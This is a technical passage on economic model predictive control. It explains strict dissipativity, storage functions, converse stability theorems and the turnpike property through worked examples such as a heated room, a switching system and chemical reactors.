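The tracking proof failed for economic costs because ℓ(x,u) − ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) can be negative. The rotated cost corrects this difference for the change in the store:

L(x,u) = ℓ(x,u) − ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) + λ(x) − λ(f(x,u))

L is zero at the optimal steady state. Strict dissipativity is the condition that L(x,u) ≥ α(|x − xₛ|) everywhere else, which is the positivity condition used in the tracking proof. A controller that minimised L would therefore settle, given suitable terminal conditions.

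The actual controller minimises ℓ, so one must still show that both costs lead to the same plan. Along a plan of N steps the values of λ cancel as before, and the total rotated cost is

ℓ(x(0),u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1),u(N−1)) − Nℓ(xₛ,uₛ) + λ(x(0)) − λ(x(N))

The controller cannot change x(0), which is the measured state, and N is fixed. If every plan must end at xₛ, λ(x(N)) is also the same for every plan. The two totals then differ only by a constant, so the same plan minimises both.

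This gives the stability theorem for economic MPC. If the system is strictly dissipative, every plan must end at xₛ, and V and λ are continuous there, then xₛ is asymptotically stable, and its region of attraction is the set of states from which a feasible plan exists. The Lyapunov function is the optimal value computed with L instead of ℓ. Diehl and colleagues proved the theorem for storage functions linear in the state, and Angeli and colleagues proved it for general ones. Grüne credits the paper by Diehl and colleagues with the key idea behind all later stability results of this kind.

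In the room example, each plan covers five hours and ends at 19 °C, where λ is zero. The rotated optimal value is therefore V − 14 + λ, where λ is taken at the current temperature and 14 kWh is the cost of five hours at the steady state. The closed loop from the background section looks as follows.

| Hour | Temperature (°C) | Optimal value V (kWh) | Stored heat λ (kWh) | Rotated optimal value (kWh) |
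|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.00 | 7.36 | 8.00 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 21.20 | 10.16 | 4.40 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 19.58 | 12.96 | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 19.00 | 14.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

V rises every hour until the room reaches 19 °C, but the stored heat falls faster, so their sum falls. In the first hour the sum falls by 0.8 kWh, which equals the extra heat that leaks out of a room four degrees too warm.

The theorem also covers designs with a terminal region and a terminal cost F. In that case F + λ takes the place of F in the rotated problem, which removes λ(x(N)) from the difference between the two totals. The terminal condition for the rotated problem then simplifies to

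F(f(x,h(x))) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x,h(x)) + ℓ(xₛ,uₛ)

Since λ has dropped out, an engineer can check this condition without knowing a storage function.

The result about averages needs the storage function λ to have a lower bound, but the stability theorem does not, as Faulwasser and colleagues remark. Consider the doubling system x+ = 2x + u with stage cost u². With λ(x) = −x², the rotated cost is 2(x + u)² + x², which is at least x², so the strict inequality holds. But −x² has no lower bound unless the state is limited, and λ decreases without limit along the path that diverges at no cost. Limiting the state to between −2 and 2 keeps λ at or above −4 and makes the system strictly dissipative. Even when the state has no limits, requiring each plan to end at 0 stops the runaway, because the stability theorem still applies.

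### A tracking problem in another form

A strictly dissipative economic problem is a tracking problem written in different terms. Zanon (2026), in *Rethinking Strict Dissipativity for Economic MPC*, describes strict dissipativity as "unveiling a hidden tracking MPC problem".

The hidden problem need not resemble one that an engineer would write down. In the room example, L is 0.2(x − 19), so the economic controller behaves exactly like a tracking controller whose penalty is proportional to the number of degrees above 19 °C and does not depend on the heat chosen. The quadratic tracking cost in the background section did penalise switching the heater off. Both controllers aim for 19 °C, but only the economic one penalises deviations according to the energy they waste.

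This narrows the case for merging the two layers of the control pyramid. If a system is strictly dissipative and its model is accurate, a tracking controller aimed at the optimal steady state will bring the system to rest at the same point as an economic controller would. The economic controller can save money only while the system is moving towards that point, either initially or after a disturbance. Zanon, Grüne and Diehl (2015) also see its main advantage in these transients. A permanent saving is possible only where something keeps changing, such as the price of electricity, or where the system isn't dissipative.

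The equivalence depends on both the cost and the dynamics, since L contains λ(f(x,u)), and on the terminal conditions. If plans may end in any state and no terminal cost accounts for the store, a plan can lower its economic cost by running the store down before the horizon ends, and the two problems no longer have the same solution.

### The switching example and its threshold

Restoring the term ωu² makes the stage cost of the switching example x² − (x − u)² + ωu², which expands to 2xu + (ω − 1)u². The weight ω penalises nonzero inputs and, since the input is the next state, discourages large swings. The best steady state is still 0, with a cost of 0.

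Take the storage function λ(x) = ((ω − 1)/2)x². The rotated cost is then

L(x,u) = ((ω − 1)/2)(x² + u²) + 2xu = (x + u)² + ((ω − 3)/2)(x² + u²)

If ω is greater than 3, both terms on the right are nonnegative and the second is positive except at 0, so the system is strictly dissipative. An economic controller whose plans must end at 0 then settles there for any horizon.

For smaller ω, this choice of λ fails, and the cycle between 1 and −1 shows that every other choice fails too. Each step of the cycle now costs ω − 3. Below ω = 3, the cycle costs less per step than the best steady state, so no storage function exists. At ω = 3, the rotated cost is (x + u)², which is never negative, so the system is dissipative. It isn't strictly dissipative, because summing the strict inequality around the cycle would give 0 ≤ −2α(1), which is impossible. Strict dissipativity therefore holds exactly when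 ω exceeds 3.

With ω = 4 and the two-step horizon used earlier, the second step again has zero cost, so the controller minimises 2xu + 3u². This gives u = −x/3, so from 0.5 the state goes to −0.167, 0.056 and −0.019. The state still changes sign at every step, as it did with ω = 0, but its magnitude falls to a third each time. The optimal value V is −x²/3, which is negative and rises towards zero as the state settles. Adding λ(x) = 1.5x² gives 7x²/6, which falls to a ninth of its value at each step.

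Below the threshold, settling is no longer guaranteed for all horizons, but a particular controller may still settle. The two-step controller settles for any ω above 2, even though the cycle would have a lower economic cost when ω is below 3. The next section discusses whether an economic controller can be stable without dissipativity.

### How to find a storage function

In the switching example, a quadratic guess was enough. For other systems, the easiest storage functions to find are linear, and they come from the calculation of the optimal steady state. That calculation minimises ℓ(x,u) subject to x = f(x,u). A Lagrange multiplier p puts a price on violating this constraint, which leads to the Lagrangian

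ℓ(x,u) + p·(x − f(x,u))

Strong duality holds if, for some Lagrange multiplier p, the optimal steady state minimises the Lagrangian over all admissible state-input pairs, including those that are not steady states. The Lagrangian is then never less than ℓ(xₛ,uₛ), and rearranging this inequality gives the dissipation inequality with λ(x) = p·x. If the steady state is the only minimiser, Grüne calls the property strict duality, which is strict dissipativity with a linear storage function.

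If another heat source warmed the room by an extra degree every hour, holding it at 19 °C would take 2 kWh less energy each hour. So p is 2 kWh per degree, which is also the heat the room stores for each degree it warms.

Diehl and colleagues show that their class of strongly dual problems includes linear systems with convex stage costs. This agrees with the earlier argument that averaging a cycle of such a system gives a steady state that costs no more. Outside the convex case, a linear storage function may not exist even if the system is strictly dissipative. In the switching example, no linear function λ(x) = px works for any ω. The rotated cost at u = 0 is px, which is negative for some x unless p = 0. With p = 0, the rotated cost is the stage cost, which is negative at x = 1 for small negative u.

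Rawlings gives the example of a stirred-tank reactor that turns a substance A into a product B. The stage cost is the cost of the feed minus the value of the product. Strong duality fails if the controller counts this cost only at the sampling instants, but holds if it integrates the cost between them. The simulated reactor settles even when the cost is counted only at the sampling instants. In that case the optimal value rotated with the linear function is not a Lyapunov function, so the failure of strong duality rules out only the stability proof that relies on it being one.

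For linear systems with quadratic costs, Willems explains that if any storage function exists, a quadratic one does too. The dissipation inequality then becomes a linear matrix inequality, which requires a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknown coefficients of λ to have no negative eigenvalues. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. In the switching example with λ(x) = cx², the matrix has rows (c, 1) and (1, ω − 1 − c). At ω = 4, both eigenvalues are positive for any c between about 0.38 and 2.62, so the storage function is not unique.

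Sum-of-squares programming extends this approach to polynomials. The engineer writes λ as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and a program searches for coefficients that make the rotated cost, less a margin, equal to a sum of squared polynomials. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so finding them proves strict dissipativity. The formula for L in the switching example is a small instance, since for ω above 3 every term in it is a square with a positive weight. A failed search does not rule out strict dissipativity, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, and a λ of higher degree might have worked.

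One can also compute storage functions by solving optimal control problems. However, Zanon proves that a value function obtained from the original economic cost can supply a storage function but never a strict one. In the room example, along the path that recovers the largest saving, the available storage falls at each step by exactly the amount saved, which leaves none of the margin that a strict storage function requires.

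Zanon's alternative uses two storage functions that are equal at the steady state and have a gap between them everywhere else. The lower one can be the total saving still recoverable on the way from x to the steady state. The upper one can be the additional cost of getting from the steady state to x. Every other storage function that is zero at the steady state lies between these two. For the room at 23 °C, the lower value is 6.64 kWh. The upper value is 9.46 kWh, the least extra energy the owner must buy to warm the room from 19 °C, compared with steady-state use over the same hours. It exceeds the 8 kWh of stored heat because heat also leaks out during the warming. The difference between the upper and lower values, 2.82 kWh, is the loss on a round trip.

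Zanon proves that, with suitable terminal conditions, such a gap is enough for an economic controller to settle. Strict dissipativity always implies the gap, but whether the converse holds for nonlinear systems is an open question. The new condition may be easier to check because both functions come from ordinary optimal control problems. Zanon computed them on a grid for a nonlinear system with two state variables. Such grids grow very quickly with the number of variables, so the condition remains difficult to check for large plants.

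### Why the controller need not know one

According to Müller and colleagues, computing a storage function for general nonlinear systems and nonconvex costs is a very hard task, for which no systematic procedure exists. However, the controller doesn't need the storage function λ, because it minimises the original stage cost. λ appears only in the proof that the resulting plans are also optimal for a tracking problem. The closed loop therefore settles if a strict storage function exists, even if no one has found it.

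The controller does need the optimal steady state, since the terminal constraint refers to it. Engineers can usually calculate that point, as they already do in the upper layer of the control pyramid. They also need reason to believe that a storage function exists. Under a controllability condition, Müller and colleagues can infer its existence from how the system is best operated, but determining that for a nonlinear plant may be no easier than finding λ.

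A known storage function also helps when the controller does not find the optimal plan. Faulwasser and colleagues distinguish an inequality that holds for every admissible state and input from a weaker one that holds only along optimal plans. The weaker inequality is enough for most of the stability results, but only if the controller solves each planning problem to optimality. The stronger one gives some robustness to approximate solutions, which are common in practice.

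### A reactor that settles

The Van de Vusse reactor, a standard test case in process control, illustrates the theory on a realistic model. Substance A flows through a stirred tank and turns into the desired product B. Some B then turns into an unwanted substance C, and pairs of A molecules combine to form another unwanted substance, D. The state consists of the concentrations of A and B and the temperature. The controller sets the flow rate, between 3 and 35 tank volumes per hour, and the temperature of the cooling jacket, between 0 and 200 °C. B leaves the tank at a rate equal to its concentration multiplied by the flow rate, and the stage cost is minus this rate.

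Like the cost for the reactor that cycles, this cost is economic, since it rewards output and doesn't refer to any set point. Yet the Van de Vusse reactor is strictly dissipative, according to a 2017 study by Faulwasser, Korda and others that Faulwasser and colleagues cite in their survey. The study used sum-of-squares programming to compute a storage function. This required replacing the exponentials in the reaction rates with polynomials, which slightly changed the best steady state. The computed function therefore proves strict dissipativity only for the approximate model.

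Faulwasser and colleagues simulated the original model with a horizon of 20 steps and required every plan to end at the optimal steady state, where the tank is at 128.5 °C and contains 2.175 mol/L of A and 1.105 mol/L of B. The closed loop converged to that steady state from the one starting state they tried. The path oscillated somewhat, which they attribute to numerical instabilities that the terminal constraint presumably causes.

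The simulation began with 1.2 moles of B per litre, more than at the steady state, and the controller kept the flow at its maximum throughout. The reactor therefore initially produced B at 42 moles per litre per hour, about 9 per cent above the 38.7 it can sustain at the steady state. The early gain came from what the tank already contained, as in the warm room.

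## Is dissipativity necessary for stability?

In the previous section's theorem, strict dissipativity is sufficient for stability. Some authors claim it is also necessary. Reinhardt and colleagues, for instance, write that the strict inequality is "sufficient but also necessary for the stability of MPC".

A finite-horizon controller can settle without dissipativity. But if the controller can move the system freely enough, dissipativity is necessary for steady operation to be optimal, and much the same holds for the optimal infinite-horizon policy to settle.

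### From unlimited savings to a profitable cycle

The main converse theorem comes from Müller, Angeli and Allgöwer (2015), in *On necessity and robustness of dissipativity in economic model predictive control*. It relies on the available storage from the previous section, which in symbols is

S(x) = sup { [ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) − ℓ(x(0),u(0))] + … + [ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) − ℓ(x(T−1),u(T−1))] }

The supremum (least upper bound) runs over every number of steps T, including zero, and over every path from x that can continue for ever within the constraints. S is never negative, because the saving is zero when T is zero.

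If S is bounded, it is itself a storage function. One way to save from x is to take some step to x+ and then save as much as possible from there, so

S(x) ≥ ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) − ℓ(x,u) + S(x+)

Rearranging this gives the dissipation inequality with λ = S. Conversely, any bounded storage function bounds the savings, so such a function exists exactly when S is bounded.

The theorem also needs a reachability condition. For some number N, the controller must be able to bring the system from every admissible state to xₛ, and from xₛ to every admissible state, in N steps. Let M be the largest amount by which the cost of a single step can exceed the steady-state cost. Suppose that steady operation is optimal but S is unbounded.

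1. Some path from a state y then saves at least 1 + 2NM. Say that it takes T steps and ends at z.
2. The controller can go from z to xₛ in N steps and from xₛ back to y in another N. This return trip costs at most 2NM more than steady operation.
3. The system is back at y with a net saving of at least 1. By repeating the cycle for ever, the controller lowers its average cost below ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) by at least 1/(T + 2N).

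This contradicts the assumption that steady operation is optimal, so S must be bounded. Under the reachability condition, steady operation is therefore optimal if and only if the system is dissipative. If only some states satisfy the condition, the theorem proves dissipativity only for paths that stay within those states.

In the switching example, the controller picks the next state directly, so it can return to the start of any path by going through 0. Moving to 0 costs nothing, and moving from 0 to any other state costs at most ω − 1. With ω = 2.5, the return costs at most 1.5, so the controller can turn any path that saves more than 1.5 into a cycle with a net saving.

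### Systems that cannot go back

The theorem fails without reachability. In *On convergence of averagely constrained economic MPC and necessity of dissipativity* (2013), Müller, Angeli and Allgöwer used examples to show that dissipativity "is not necessary, but comes close to being so". They added in a 2015 paper that a system can be optimally operated at steady state without being dissipative only if part of its behaviour is uncontrollable.

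Steady operation can be optimal without dissipativity, as a system whose input has no effect shows. Let x lie between −1 and 1, with dynamics x+ = x/(1 + |x|) and stage cost −|x|. The only steady state is 0, at a cost of 0. Starting from 1, the state moves to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The average cost tends to 0, so steady operation is optimal. But the total saving is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound. It reaches 2.9 after 10 steps, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. The available storage is therefore infinite, so no storage function exists.

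Yet 0 is asymptotically stable, whatever the controller does. The system cannot return to 1, so it cannot repeat the savings in a cycle.

### Controllability near the steady state

It is a strong assumption that a plant can move from the steady state to every other state and back. A second theorem in the 2015 paper uses weaker conditions: the steady state must lie strictly inside the constraints, and the linear approximation of the dynamics there must be controllable, meaning suitable inputs can steer the approximation from any state to any other.

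In return, the theorem assumes somewhat more than the optimality of steady operation. For every distance δ there must be a number of steps t̄, the same for all paths, such that each path comes within δ of xₛ during its first t̄ steps, or has a running average cost of at least ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) from step t̄ onwards, or both. The conclusion is that the system is dissipative on all admissible states.

*Additional material to the paper 'On necessity and robustness of dissipativity'*, by Müller, Angeli and Allgöwer, proves this by again building a profitable cycle. If a path has a very large total saving, its running average cost is still below the steady-state cost after many steps, so it must pass close to xₛ early on. The same argument applies to the rest of the path, so it must keep returning close to xₛ until little of the saving remains. Most of the saving therefore falls between the first visit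 and the last. Because the system is controllable near xₛ, a short manoeuvre of bounded cost leads from the last visit back to the first and closes the cycle.

The system never has to return to its distant starting point, because the stretch before the first visit lasts at most t̄ steps and can save only a limited amount. The example with the useless input meets the assumption about paths, since every path is within δ of 0 after about 1/δ steps. It fails only the controllability condition, so the theorem needs that condition too.

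### Where strictness comes in

Both theorems deliver plain dissipativity, whereas the stability proof needs the strict kind. Müller and colleagues, in *On the role of dissipativity in economic model predictive control*, give an example that separates the two. The dynamics are x+ = u, with x and u between −1 and 1, and the stage cost is

(x² + u²) · ((x − 1)² + u²) · (x² + (u − 1)²)

This cost is zero for staying at 0, moving from 0 to 1 and moving from 1 to 0, and positive for everything else. Steady operation at 0 is therefore optimal, and any path that matches its average must keep coming back close to 0. But the round trip from 0 to 1 and back also has zero cost, so the system cannot be strictly dissipative, for the same reason as in the switching example at ω = 3. An optimal controller may stay at 0 or alternate between 0 and 1 for ever.

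The same paper identifies a property that is equivalent to strict dissipativity with a bounded storage function if the system is controllable near xₛ. For all paths whose total cost exceeds that of steady operation by at most a given amount, there must be a common limit on the number of steps each path spends farther than a given distance from xₛ. This limit may grow at most in proportion to the allowed excess cost. In the example no such limit exists, because a path can visit 1 any number of times without adding any excess cost.

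However, the theorem describes the best way to run a plant and does not show whether a controller could stabilise a plant that lacks dissipativity.

### The optimal policy over an infinite horizon

Suppose a policy minimises the long-run average cost and brings every state to xₛ. Its average cost is then ℓ(xₛ,uₛ), and no path can have a lower average. Steady operation is therefore optimal and, given reachability, the system is dissipative by the first converse theorem. It is still uncertain how strict the dissipativity must be for such a policy.

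Olanrewaju and Maciejowski (2016), in *Implications of Dissipativity on Stability of Economic Model Predictive Control*, answer this question for linear systems with quadratic stage costs that can be positive or negative. Such costs arise in wave energy, where absorbed power depends on the product of a buoy's velocity and the force the controller applies. Their terminal cost is a solution of the Riccati equation, the standard equation for the optimal value of a linear-quadratic problem. This gives the finite-horizon controller the same policy as an infinite-horizon controller.

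They prove that the closed loop is asymptotically stable if and only if the system has two quadratic storage functions whose difference has full rank. It is enough to compare the smallest and largest storage functions, which standard optimisation software can compute. If their difference has full rank, it is positive at every state except the steady state. Zanon's condition requires such a difference, and for this class of systems the condition is necessary as well as sufficient for stability.

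The switching example fits the theorem if one ignores the limits on x and u. Then λ(x) = cx² is a storage function when c > 0 and c(ω − 1 − c) ≥ 1.

| Weight ω | Values of c that work | Infinite-horizon policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 to 2.62 | x+ = −0.38x, which settles |
| 3 | 1 only | x+ = −x, which changes sign for ever |
| Below 3 | none | no policy that settles is optimal |

Here, requiring two storage functions to exist gives the same threshold as requiring strict dissipativity. Olanrewaju and Maciejowski nevertheless conclude that strict dissipativity is not required, citing two systems that settle without it. The disagreement comes largely from their definition of strict dissipativity, which requires a margin that grows with the input as well as the state.

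Both of their systems have redundant inputs. One has the dynamics x₁+ = 1.15x₁ + u₁ − u₂ and x₂+ = 0.1x₁ + 1.1x₂, with stage cost 2(x₂ − x₁)(u₁ − u₂). Raising both inputs by the same amount changes neither the next state nor the cost, so no margin in the inputs is possible. But with the storage function they compute, the rotated cost is at least 0.07|x|². The system is therefore strictly dissipative in the usual sense, which requires a margin only in the state. Their other example is also strictly dissipative in this sense.

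The choice of terminal cost also matters, because the Riccati equation can have several solutions. For the system x+ = 2x + u with stage cost u², the function px² satisfies the dissipation inequality with a gap for every p between −3 and 0. The terminal cost 3x² solves the Riccati equation and gives x+ = x/2. A terminal cost of zero also solves it, but the controller then applies no input and the state doubles at each step. The theorem concerns the larger solution, which is the minimum cost of bringing the state to zero.

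### A controller that settles without dissipativity

Dissipativity is not necessary for a finite-horizon controller to be stable, as the switching example shows when every plan must end at 0. With ω = 2.5, the stage cost is 2xu + 1.5u². The cycle between 1 and −1 then has an average cost of −0.5, which is below the best steady state's cost of 0, so the system is not dissipative.

With a horizon of two steps, the second input must be 0 and adds nothing to the objective, so the controller minimises 2xu + 1.5u² over the first input, u. The minimum is at u = −x/1.5, which gives the closed loop x+ = −x/1.5. The magnitude of the state shrinks by a third at every step, so the state converges to 0 from any starting point.

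With three steps, the controller also chooses a second input. If the first input is u, the best second input is −u/1.5, which lowers the cost by u²/1.5. The controller then minimises 2xu + 0.833u², which gives u = −1.2x. Each swing is a fifth larger than the last until the state reaches its limits, after which it alternates between 1 and −1.

| Step | State (two-step plans) | Cost | State (three-step plans) | Cost |
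|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.167 | 0.500 | −0.060 |
| 1 | −0.333 | −0.074 | −0.600 | −0.086 |
| 2 | 0.222 | −0.033 | 0.720 | −0.124 |
| 3 | −0.148 | −0.015 | −0.864 | −0.228 |
| 4 | 0.099 | −0.007 | 1.000 | −0.500 |
| 5 | −0.066 | −0.003 | −1.000 | −0.500 |

The two-step controller saves more at first, but its savings shrink as the state shrinks. It is stable because its horizon is too short for the optimisation to find the cycle.

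By the same calculation, a controller with a horizon of N steps settles when ω exceeds 1 + 2cos(π/(2N − 1)). This threshold is 2 for two steps, 2.62 for three, 2.80 for four and 2.97 for ten, and it approaches 3 without reaching it. For any ω below 3, the controller cycles if the horizon is long enough. So in this example, dissipativity is necessary for the controller to settle at every horizon, but strict dissipativity isn't, because at ω = 3 the controller still settles at every finite horizon, though more slowly as the horizon grows.

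Designers can also deliberately make a controller settle. *Convergence Filters for Efficient Economic MPC of Non-dissipative Systems* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds constraints to the planning problem that force convergence, and tests them on a classical stirred-tank reactor that is not dissipative. Changing the terminal cost can have a similar effect. In a third example from Olanrewaju and Maciejowski, no two storage functions have a full-rank difference, and part of the state keeps changing sign forever under the infinite-horizon policy. With the terminal cost |x|² and a horizon of 20 steps, the simulated system settled.

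*Towards necessary and sufficient stability conditions for NMPC* (2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions, in continuous time, for the closed loop to converge to the optimal steady state. It derives them by tracking the Hamiltonian, which is the running cost plus the rate of change of the state weighted by a multiplier, from one plan to the next. The paper assumes strict dissipativity, so its conditions distinguish between controllers for a dissipative system and cannot show that dissipativity itself is necessary.

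Calling dissipativity "sufficient but also necessary" for stability is too strong unless the conditions are stated. *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (2021) claims necessity only under a controllability assumption and with a steady state inside the constraints. Zanon and colleagues wrote in their paper on periodic control that they knew of no result on whether strict dissipativity is necessary for stability.

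Reinhardt and colleagues argue that every stable economic problem is a tracking problem with a modified cost. The two-step controller at ω = 2.5 is a counterexample. Rotating the cost doesn't change its total around a cycle. The costs of the two steps between 1 and −1 therefore always add up to −1, so no storage function can make both nonnegative. Their argument is stronger for controllers that reproduce the optimal infinite-horizon policy, which are their main interest.

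### Cycles and sets

When the best behaviour is a cycle, the dissipation inequality needs only one change: the average cost of the cycle replaces the steady-state cost. If c is that average, the system must satisfy

λ(f(x,u)) − λ(x) ≤ ℓ(x,u) − c

Summation then shows that no path can have an average below c. In the strict version, the margin grows with the distance from the cycle.

The switching example with ω = 2.5 satisfies this condition for the cycle between 1 and −1, where c = −0.5. With λ(x) = 0.75x², the rotated cost is

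0.75(x + u)² + 0.5(1 + xu)

Within the limits on x and u, both terms are nonnegative, and they are both zero only for the moves from 1 to −1 and from −1 to 1. So the system passes the strict test for its cycle, even though it fails the test for its steady state.

The inequality above came after two more complicated formulations. Zanon and colleagues used a separate storage function for each phase of the cycle, while Müller, Grüne and Allgöwer treated one whole cycle of P steps as a single step of a larger system. The cycle is a steady state of that larger system, so the converse theorems still apply, but they now require controllability of the larger system. Müller reports a 2018 result that both formulations are equivalent to the inequality under some technical conditions.

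That result also bears on an observation by Zanon and colleagues, who found the same rotated cost in every phase of all their examples and could not tell whether this was a coincidence. In their example with the quartic cost, the two storage functions differ only by a constant, 2/3. The two steps of the cycle cost −1/3 and −5/3, so each differs from their average of −1 by the same amount. Measuring both steps against the average makes the second storage function unnecessary.

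For cycles, if the margin covers the input as well as the state and the terminal conditions are suitable, the closed loop follows the cycle in the right order. With a margin in the state alone, the theorem guarantees only that the state approaches the points of the cycle. The earlier example with two points of equal cost has only this weaker margin, which is why its controller may jump between them.

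The condition extends to any path, even an irregular one, if c is the best average cost along it. Arastou and colleagues use a version for sets of steady states with equal cost and prove that the closed loop converges to the set. For the system x+ = x + u with stage cost u², every value of x is an optimal steady state, so convergence to the set does not determine where the system ends up.

Müller describes a way to look for the best regime without guessing it first, by searching for the largest c, together with a λ, for which the inequality holds everywhere. Any c that works is a lower bound on the average cost of every path. If the rotated cost for the optimal c and λ is zero only along a cycle, that cycle is the best way to run the system. In the switching example with ω = 2.5, the largest c is −0.5, and the rotated cost is zero only at the two moves of the cycle. For polynomial systems,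 sum-of-squares programming can solve a relaxed version of the search efficiently.

Dissipativity is still hard to check on a real plant. *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Microgrids* (2026) assumes strict periodic dissipativity to show that a controller for a small power grid with periodic demand is stable. It leaves to further research whether the grid has that property.

### When the constraints change

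Operators often tighten or relax limits. These limits determine the states and inputs for which the dissipation inequality must hold, and they help determine the optimal steady state. Tightening a limit preserves dissipativity if the optimal steady state remains admissible, because the same storage function still works on the smaller set. Relaxing a limit, even slightly, can destroy dissipativity.

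The system x+ = u with stage cost (x + u)² + x² − x⁴, where x and u lie between −1 and 1, is dissipative with λ = 0 because the cost is never negative and is zero at the steady state 0. Widening the limits by one per cent, to ±1.01, leaves the best steady state at 0, but alternating between 1.01 and −1.01 now gives a cost of about −0.02 per step. This is lower than the steady-state cost, so the system is no longer dissipative.

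The original limits were a borderline case, since alternating between 1 and −1 cost exactly as much as staying at 0. Müller and colleagues prove in their 2015 paper that sufficiently small changes cannot destroy dissipativity if the functions involved are smooth and three further conditions hold:

- The optimal steady state is the only minimiser of the rotated cost, which rules out ties such as the one above.
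- The constraints active at the steady state are independent of one another, so that their prices are unique.
- Around the steady state, the relevant costs curve upwards in the directions that the active constraints leave open.

The new storage function is the old one plus a small linear term. At the steady state, the slope of λ must equal the Lagrange multiplier from the steady-state calculation. When a limit moves, the steady state and its multiplier shift slightly, and the linear term corrects the slope to match. Because the steady state was the only minimiser, the rotated cost is above its minimum everywhere else, and it stays above it after a small enough change. The result also covers small changes in the stage cost and the dynamics. In the switching example, a small error in ω is harmless at ω = 3.5 but can cause failure at ω = 3.

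Some convex problems remain dissipative even after large changes to their constraints. If the rotated cost and the existing constraints are convex, adding a suitable convex constraint can make any admissible steady state optimal, and the original storage function still works. The heated room is an example. Suppose the occupants raise the minimum temperature from 19 to 21 °C. The optimal steady state moves to 21 °C, where the heater must deliver 3.2 kWh an hour. With the same storage function, λ(x) = 2(x − 19), the rotated cost becomes 0.2(x − 21), which is positive at every temperature above the new minimum.

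## How the planning horizon affects stability

The stability theorem for strictly dissipative systems requires every plan to end at the optimal steady state. According to *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*, engineers often leave out such conditions and lengthen the horizon until the closed loop behaves well. This avoids a constraint that may be impossible to satisfy from distant starting states. But a controller whose plans may end anywhere can cut its costs by emptying the store before the horizon ends, and the length of the horizon determines how much harm that does.

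### What a free end point changes

Rotating the cost leaves the optimal plan unchanged only if λ(x(N)) is the same for every plan. With a free end point, λ(x(N)) depends on the plan. Minimising the economic cost is then the same as minimising

L(x(0),u(0)) + … + L(x(N−1),u(N−1)) + λ(x(N))

The controller thus solves a tracking problem with the storage function λ as an unintended terminal cost. Minimising the rotated costs L pulls the planned states towards the steady state, while minimising λ pulls the last one towards wherever λ is lowest.

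In the heated room, the storage function is lowest at the optimal steady state, 19 °C, so five-hour plans follow the same path with or without the constraint. In the doubling system x+ = 2x + u with stage cost u², by contrast, the storage function λ(x) = −x² is highest at the steady state 0 and lowest at the limits on the state.

### The turnpike property

The state x starts at 2 and must stay between −2 and 2 at every step of the plan, including the last. Faulwasser and colleagues use this system to show what optimal plans look like without a terminal constraint. For a horizon of ten steps, the optimal plan is x(k) = 2(2^(10−k) + 2^k)/(2^10 + 1).

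| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned state | 2.000 | 1.003 | 0.507 | 0.265 | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.265 | 0.507 | 1.003 | 2.000 |

The first few inputs bring the state down and account for almost all of the plan's cost. The later inputs are tiny, so the state keeps doubling until it reaches the limit exactly at the end of the horizon. With a horizon of twenty steps, the beginning and end of the plan are nearly unchanged, but the middle is longer and comes within 0.004 of the steady state.

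The turnpike property means that, for any given distance from the steady state, the number of steps an optimal plan spends beyond that distance has a bound that does not depend on the horizon. John von Neumann observed such behaviour in the first half of the twentieth century, and Dorfman and co-authors coined the name in 1958. A turnpike is an American toll road, and on a long enough journey it is worth driving out of the way to join it and staying on it until near the destination.

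The bound follows from strict dissipativity. Suppose that the controller could steer the system from x towards xₛ so quickly that the total cost in excess of steady operation stays below some K, however long the horizon. The optimal plan cannot cost more than that. Let d(k) be the distance of x(k) from xₛ, and let R be the difference between the largest and smallest values of λ. Adding up the strict dissipation inequality along the optimal plan gives

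α(d(0)) + … + α(d(N−1)) ≤ K + λ(x(0)) − λ(x(N)) ≤ K + R

Every step farther than ε from the steady state adds at least α(ε) to the left-hand side, so there can be at most (K + R)/α(ε) such steps. This bound does not depend on N.

In the doubling system, α(d) = d² and R = 4. Halving the state at every step costs 3x² in total, so K = 12 for a start at 2. The plan can therefore be farther than 0.5 from the steady state for at most 16/0.25 = 64 steps. This bound is loose, since the actual number is five for every horizon of five steps or more, but it holds for any horizon. Faulwasser and colleagues add that, conversely, the turnpike property implies strict dissipativity under suitable technical conditions.

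### Why the closed loop never reaches the end of the plan

In the table, the plan leaves the steady state in its second half. The controller carries out only the first step, from 2 to 1.003, and then computes a new ten-step plan, in which the departure again comes in the second half. Because the horizon moves forward with each step, the departure always lies several steps ahead, and the state actually follows 2, 1.003, 0.504, 0.255, 0.130 and so on.

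The end of the plan still slightly influences the first input, so the state settles where the two effects balance rather than at 0.

| Horizon | Resting point |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.0059 |
| 20 | 0.0000057 |

A smaller state moves away from 0. With a horizon of ten, the controller applies no input at 0.001, since the state can double ten times without passing 2. The steady state is therefore not asymptotically stable for any of these horizons. It is practically asymptotically stable, meaning that the system converges to a neighbourhood of the steady state that shrinks to a point as the horizon grows.

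The proof modifies the shifted plan of the tracking theorem, which gained its additional step at the end. Here the additional step goes in the middle, where the plan is close to the steady state. A short manoeuvre takes the system to xₛ, and another takes it back to the old path. The extra step costs about ℓ(xₛ,uₛ), with an error e(N) that shrinks as longer plans pass closer to xₛ. Combining this with the strict dissipation inequality, and writing W for V + λ, gives

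W(x+) ≤ W(x) − α(|x − xₛ|) + e(N)

W falls as long as α(|x − xₛ|) is larger than e(N). Closer to xₛ, the inequality no longer guarantees this, so the proof only shows convergence to a neighbourhood of xₛ.

Faulwasser and colleagues prove practical stability for sufficiently long horizons under these conditions:

- The system is strictly dissipative with a bounded storage function, and the constraint sets are closed and bounded.
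- The optimal steady state lies strictly inside the constraints.
- From every starting state considered, some admissible inputs bring the system to the steady state exponentially fast.
- The linear approximation of the dynamics at the steady state is controllable, which makes the two manoeuvres possible.

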